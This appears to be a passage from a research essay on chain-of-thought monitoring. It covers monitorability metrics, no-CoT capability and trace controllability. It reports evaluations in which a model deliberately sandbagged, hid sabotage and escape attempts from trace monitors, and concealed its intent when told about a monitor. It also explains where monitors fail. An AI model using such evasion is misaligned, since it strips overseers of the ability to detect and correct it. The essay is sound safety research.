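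The method also helped with models whose traces were undamaged. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and so did probes that read the models' internal vectors. The traces also became more relevant to the final answers. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it does not create the incentive OpenAI warned about, which is for models to fool a monitor.

The compression result is most relevant to edits made for capability. It suggests that a developer could shorten traces for efficiency and later recover some of what a monitor had lost, but it does not establish that the model would keep its shorter traces or all of its performance. It also does not cover the other kinds of edit, although a model that had learned to leave out admissions would resemble the one trained against a monitor.

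The reward has two weaknesses that bear directly on premise 6. It links the trace to the output, but the evidence Redwood feared losing concerns goals that may not affect the output at all. Anwar and colleagues also say their analysis may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether it recognizes a test.

The other weakness is that the reward uses the model's own probabilities to measure how informative a trace is. A trace in a private code that the model could read, like the shifted Catalan numbers, might earn full reward even if no person could understand it. Anwar and colleagues generally did not see private codes develop, but they consider them possible in theory. A developer who used this reward would still need to check that people could read the traces.

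## How much readable reasoning reveals as models grow more capable

Traces could reveal less with each new model even if a developer avoids every harmful kind of edit. More capable models can do more without writing anything down, and they may have more control over what they do write. So whether premise 6 holds depends partly on trends that have little to do with how developers repair traces.

### How researchers score monitorability

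To score a monitor, researchers need cases where they already know the answer to its question, such as whether a model cheated. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of cheating attempts that the monitor flags. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of honest attempts that it correctly leaves alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI multiplies the two:

monitorability = TPR × TNR.

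A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags attempts at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it never clears an honest attempt.

Suppose the same monitor checks 1,000 attempts from each of two models, and the first model cheats five times as often as the second.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 100 | 20 |
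| Cheating attempts flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Honest attempts flagged by mistake | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| TPR × TNR | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

F1, a more common measure, combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct. It makes the second model look far harder to monitor, although the monitor tells cheating from honest work equally well for both models. OpenAI chose the product because it doesn't change with how often a model cheats. But the product doesn't show what share of alarms are false, and 49 of the monitor's 65 alarms about the second model are.

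The score also depends on which model is used as the monitor. OpenAI mostly used GPT-5 Thinking in its original tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in its later tests of GPT-6 Astra, so scores from the two sets are not directly comparable.

OpenAI has three ways of establishing the right answer:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and measure whether the model's answers shift. If they do, the monitor should find signs of the hint's influence. One test warns a model that showing advanced cybersecurity knowledge will prevent its deployment, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model chose wrong answers on purpose.
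- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence that the model took one of the valid routes.
- **Outcome tests** use tasks where the result gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have cheated.

### OpenAI's results from December 2025

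OpenAI ran 13 evaluations of these kinds in 24 environments. It found most leading reasoning models fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything generally did best. Longer traces were easier to monitor. The worst result was very low monitorability in a test of whether traces reveal that a model is trying to please the user.

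Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability. In two of OpenAI's largest training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might be different.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of 100, and compared them at equal accuracy. It found that a small model reasoning at length could match a large model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. The small model needed more computation to run, and choosing it could also mean slightly lower accuracy. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a *monitorability tax*. It trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend.

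A developer who wants to correct traces has a similar reason to prefer the small model, because it writes down more of the steps that might need correcting. But a company trying to reduce computing costs may choose the large model, which leaves less text for either purpose.

Follow-up questions can sometimes give a monitor more text to examine. OpenAI asked four of its models questions such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote before replying. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, so the follow-up reasoning revealed more than the replies did. These results were preliminary. OpenAI later released datasets and code from the evaluations so that other developers could report their own scores.

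### What a model can do without writing

The benefit of longer traces disappears if a model doesn't need to write them. Researchers measure what a model can do without a chain of thought (no-CoT) as a *time horizon*. They estimate how long people take to do various tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time when it has to answer immediately.

Researchers studying 35 open-weight models found that the time horizon doubles with every 4.2-fold increase in parameters or 1.3-fold increase in layers. By these estimates, a model with ten times the parameters could handle tasks about three times as long, and a model with twice the layers could handle tasks about six times as long. But models with more parameters usually have more layers too, so the two estimates partly measure the same growth and do not show what would happen if a developer increased only parameters or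 only layers.

On a rough reading of the results, recent models without a full trace are about eight doublings short of what they can do with one. Closing that gap would take about 97,000 times as many parameters, but only about eight times as many layers. The parameter estimate suggests that models will need written reasoning for a long time, while the layer estimate suggests that they might not. Both forecasts extrapolate far beyond the data, so neither is reliable. It is especially unclear which would apply to looped models, because looping adds depth without adding parameters.

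Astra made an unusually large jump in what it could do without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests on competition mathematics, Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase of about three doublings in one generation. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning, including tasks where it had to give a number immediately and so could not reason in its answer. OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off.

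For tasks within this range, a monitor may have only actions and outputs to examine. Readable reasoning also improves performance less, because the trace contains fewer steps to correct.

### Why ordinary progress reduces the need for text

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues published a study of how pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and controllability. They found that no-CoT reasoning improved with some architectural changes and with lower *perplexity* in the base model, the model that pre-training produces.

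Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in real text. If p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> are the probabilities it gives to the n tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p<sub>1</sub> + … + log p<sub>n</sub>) / n).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, its perplexity is 2.

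Pre-training directly aims to lower perplexity, so a company can make written reasoning less necessary just by building a better base model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with less need for written reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons. The evidence is correlational, and other improvements often arrive at the same time as lower perplexity. Even so, it weakens any forecast that readable reasoning will remain informative as long as companies avoid latent architectures.

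The study also found that reinforcement learning, like model-generated data, can increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that both measures, though imperfect, indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

### A sudden rise in controllability

The evidence on controllability was encouraging in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

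Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with longer reasoning and with training. When researchers trained a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its score fell by more than a factor of ten.

Six months later, Astra's results reversed much of this good news. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI compared traces of similar length because short ones are easier to control. The increase appeared across three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. The UK institute's tests also showed a rise, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, although Astra's control still weakened over longer stretches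 of reasoning.

Controllability rose markedly during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning traces, and quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the rise. It is still looking for the cause, but has found that controllability increased together with the model's capability without a chain of thought.

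A model might score well on CoT-Control for two reasons, and only the second requires much skill at shaping reasoning. First, if the model can answer without a reasoning trace, it can fill the trace with whatever the user wants. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, Astra described a quiet room and still answered correctly. Second, a model might work through the problem in the trace while obeying the instruction, as Astra did when it wrote out a physics calculation in alternating capital and lowercase letters.

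The first case shows that a trace can be irrelevant. The second shows that a model can change the appearance of useful reasoning, which is closer to the skill it needs to edit its own reasoning. CoT-Control would be more informative if researchers reported separate scores for questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning and questions that it can't.

### What monitors lost with Astra

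OpenAI also ran its earlier monitorability tests on Astra. On average across the tests, a monitor reading only the trace did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, and so did a monitor that could see everything. But a monitor reading only actions and outputs did better with Astra.

Some of that improvement was real. In two tests, Astra's final answers were more likely to acknowledge what had influenced them. But in another test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a violation, which is not very reassuring.

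The traces revealed less mostly because they were shorter. Astra's traces often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long traces of the same length, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in two others. One of those two tested whether an opinion in a health question influenced the answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its trace gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion.

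Length therefore can't explain everything, and neither can legibility. The UK institute found that people could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed and contained more unclear phrases than its predecessors' reasoning.

OpenAI then measured how well Astra could evade monitors when told to. One test was for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. When instructed to sandbag, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they were also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

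A model's actions are little help in detecting sandbagging because a deliberate mistake looks like an accidental one. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also sees actions and outputs, caught almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes on those questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Sabotage was easier to catch. Astra often evaded monitors that could read only its reasoning trace, but a highly sensitive monitor that could also see its actions missed almost nothing. The production system was less reliable at judging urgency and sometimes failed to give an incident the highest priority.

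These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it would choose to do it. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But one result also concerns inclination. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy target, telling it about a trace monitor made that monitor less likely to catch it, even though OpenAI hadn't asked it to hide. A monitor that could see its actions still caught every successful attack.

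### Whether better self-correction makes concealment easier

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives three reasons why reasoning traces now reveal less. First, models mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI models, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. Second, models can do more without written reasoning. Third, AI is "becoming better at reasoning about and manipulating its own reasoning process".

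That last cause conflicts with the performance argument. To repair its trace, a model has to be able to examine and change its own reasoning. If training improves this ability, the model might use it to correct a sum, or to leave out evidence that it cheated.

Correcting a mistake and hiding an intention still require different skills. To correct 45 to 47, a model must know that −24 + 71 is 47, but it doesn't need to know what a monitor is looking for. It can also write the mistake first and correct it afterwards with a line such as "Ah, I made a mistake", leaving both answers in the trace. To hide its intentions, a model has to recognise which thoughts would look suspicious and finish the task without ever writing them in the trace, because a monitor can read a suspicious sentence even if the model later retracts it.

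Results from earlier models suggest that the skills can develop separately. OpenAI's o3 located 91% of first errors in written arithmetic, yet none of the models in the March study controlled more than 15.4% of its traces. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its work during reinforcement learning, while similar training made OLMo less controllable. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but these results are hard to explain if a single skill improves both.

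Astra is less reassuring because its controllability rose during reinforcement learning, but Pachocki's explanation still needs more evidence. Shorter traces accounted for the largest part of Astra's decline in ordinary monitorability, which fits better with a reduced need to write than with deliberate manipulation. Greater control more convincingly explains the sandbagging results, where Astra hid something because researchers told it to.

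In another experiment using impossible coding tasks, asking Astra to be less monitorable made its cheating harder to detect, but asking it to be more monitorable did not make detection easier than usual. This suggests that Astra's control is limited, so a developer can't assume that a model able to obscure its reasoning can also make it clearer on request.

### Training on instructions about reasoning

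CoT-Control measures whether a model follows instructions about its reasoning trace, so training a model to follow such instructions would raise its score almost by definition. Yakovleva and colleagues used small edits to do this kind of training. Their instructions, like those in CoT-Control, included rules about capital letters, so the same training would very likely raise a CoT-Control score.

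It is less clear how much this would help a model conceal misbehaviour. When OpenAI searched for prompts that made models better at controlling their traces, the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. Yakovleva's group saw more transfer, at least when it trained on a fixed set of edits. But following a new formatting rule is very different from pursuing an unstated goal of avoiding suspicion.

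Training on such instructions might therefore raise the score without creating much danger, but it would also make the score less useful as an early warning. Testing on kinds of instruction kept out of training would help. A harder test would measure whether a monitor still catches cheating when the model has a reason to hide it.

Training on repaired errors is different again, because a corrected sum contains no instruction about how the model should write. Whether it would raise controllability is an open question. Researchers could test this by running CoT-Control on a model before and after Yang and colleagues' Intervention Training, and doing the same with a copy trained on its own unedited solutions. They would need the copy for comparison because training on model-generated data can raise controllability by itself. If the score of the model trained on corrections rose no more than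 the copy's, learning from corrections probably would not be the cause of any increase.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The best reply to these worries is that a model that can control its trace still has limited serial depth. If it needs text to carry out a harmful plan, it must write at least the necessary intermediate results where a monitor can see them. It could hide them only by using a code, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal essential reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

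The most direct evidence comes from a test that gave models a software task and a secret mathematics problem to solve at the same time. Researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it could not do them in one pass. Neither Astra nor Sol solved the problems undetected. Sol could solve some of them on their own but nearly always failed them alongside the software task. Astra could still solve those, but a monitor that saw its reasoning trace and actions detected the extra work every time.

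Two other results suggest the same thing. The gap in ordinary monitorability between Astra and Sol narrowed as traces grew longer. In a test where Astra had to secretly break out of a restricted environment, it evaded the trace monitor less often at higher reasoning effort, apparently because it had more chances to mention what it was doing.

But the mathematics test favoured the monitor, which was told to look for irrelevant mathematics. A monitor in ordinary use may have no description of what to look for, and harmful work may resemble the assigned task. Someone planning a theft from company accounts needs much of the same arithmetic as an honest accountant. A model could write out all of that arithmetic in plain language without mentioning the theft, because the purpose of a calculation is often much easier to track without writing it down than the steps are.

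The limit on serial depth therefore protects the readability of the steps a developer most needs to repair mistakes, but not of a short thought about why the model is doing the task.

The protection also weakens for any fixed harmful task as no-CoT capability rises. If a task takes a person ten minutes and depends on the same skills as the competition problems, it would have been beyond Sol's no-CoT time horizon but within Astra's. New models will also attempt longer and harder projects that may still need written reasoning, so monitoring remains useful for those. But it may not reveal simpler misbehaviour that models can now carry out without written reasoning.
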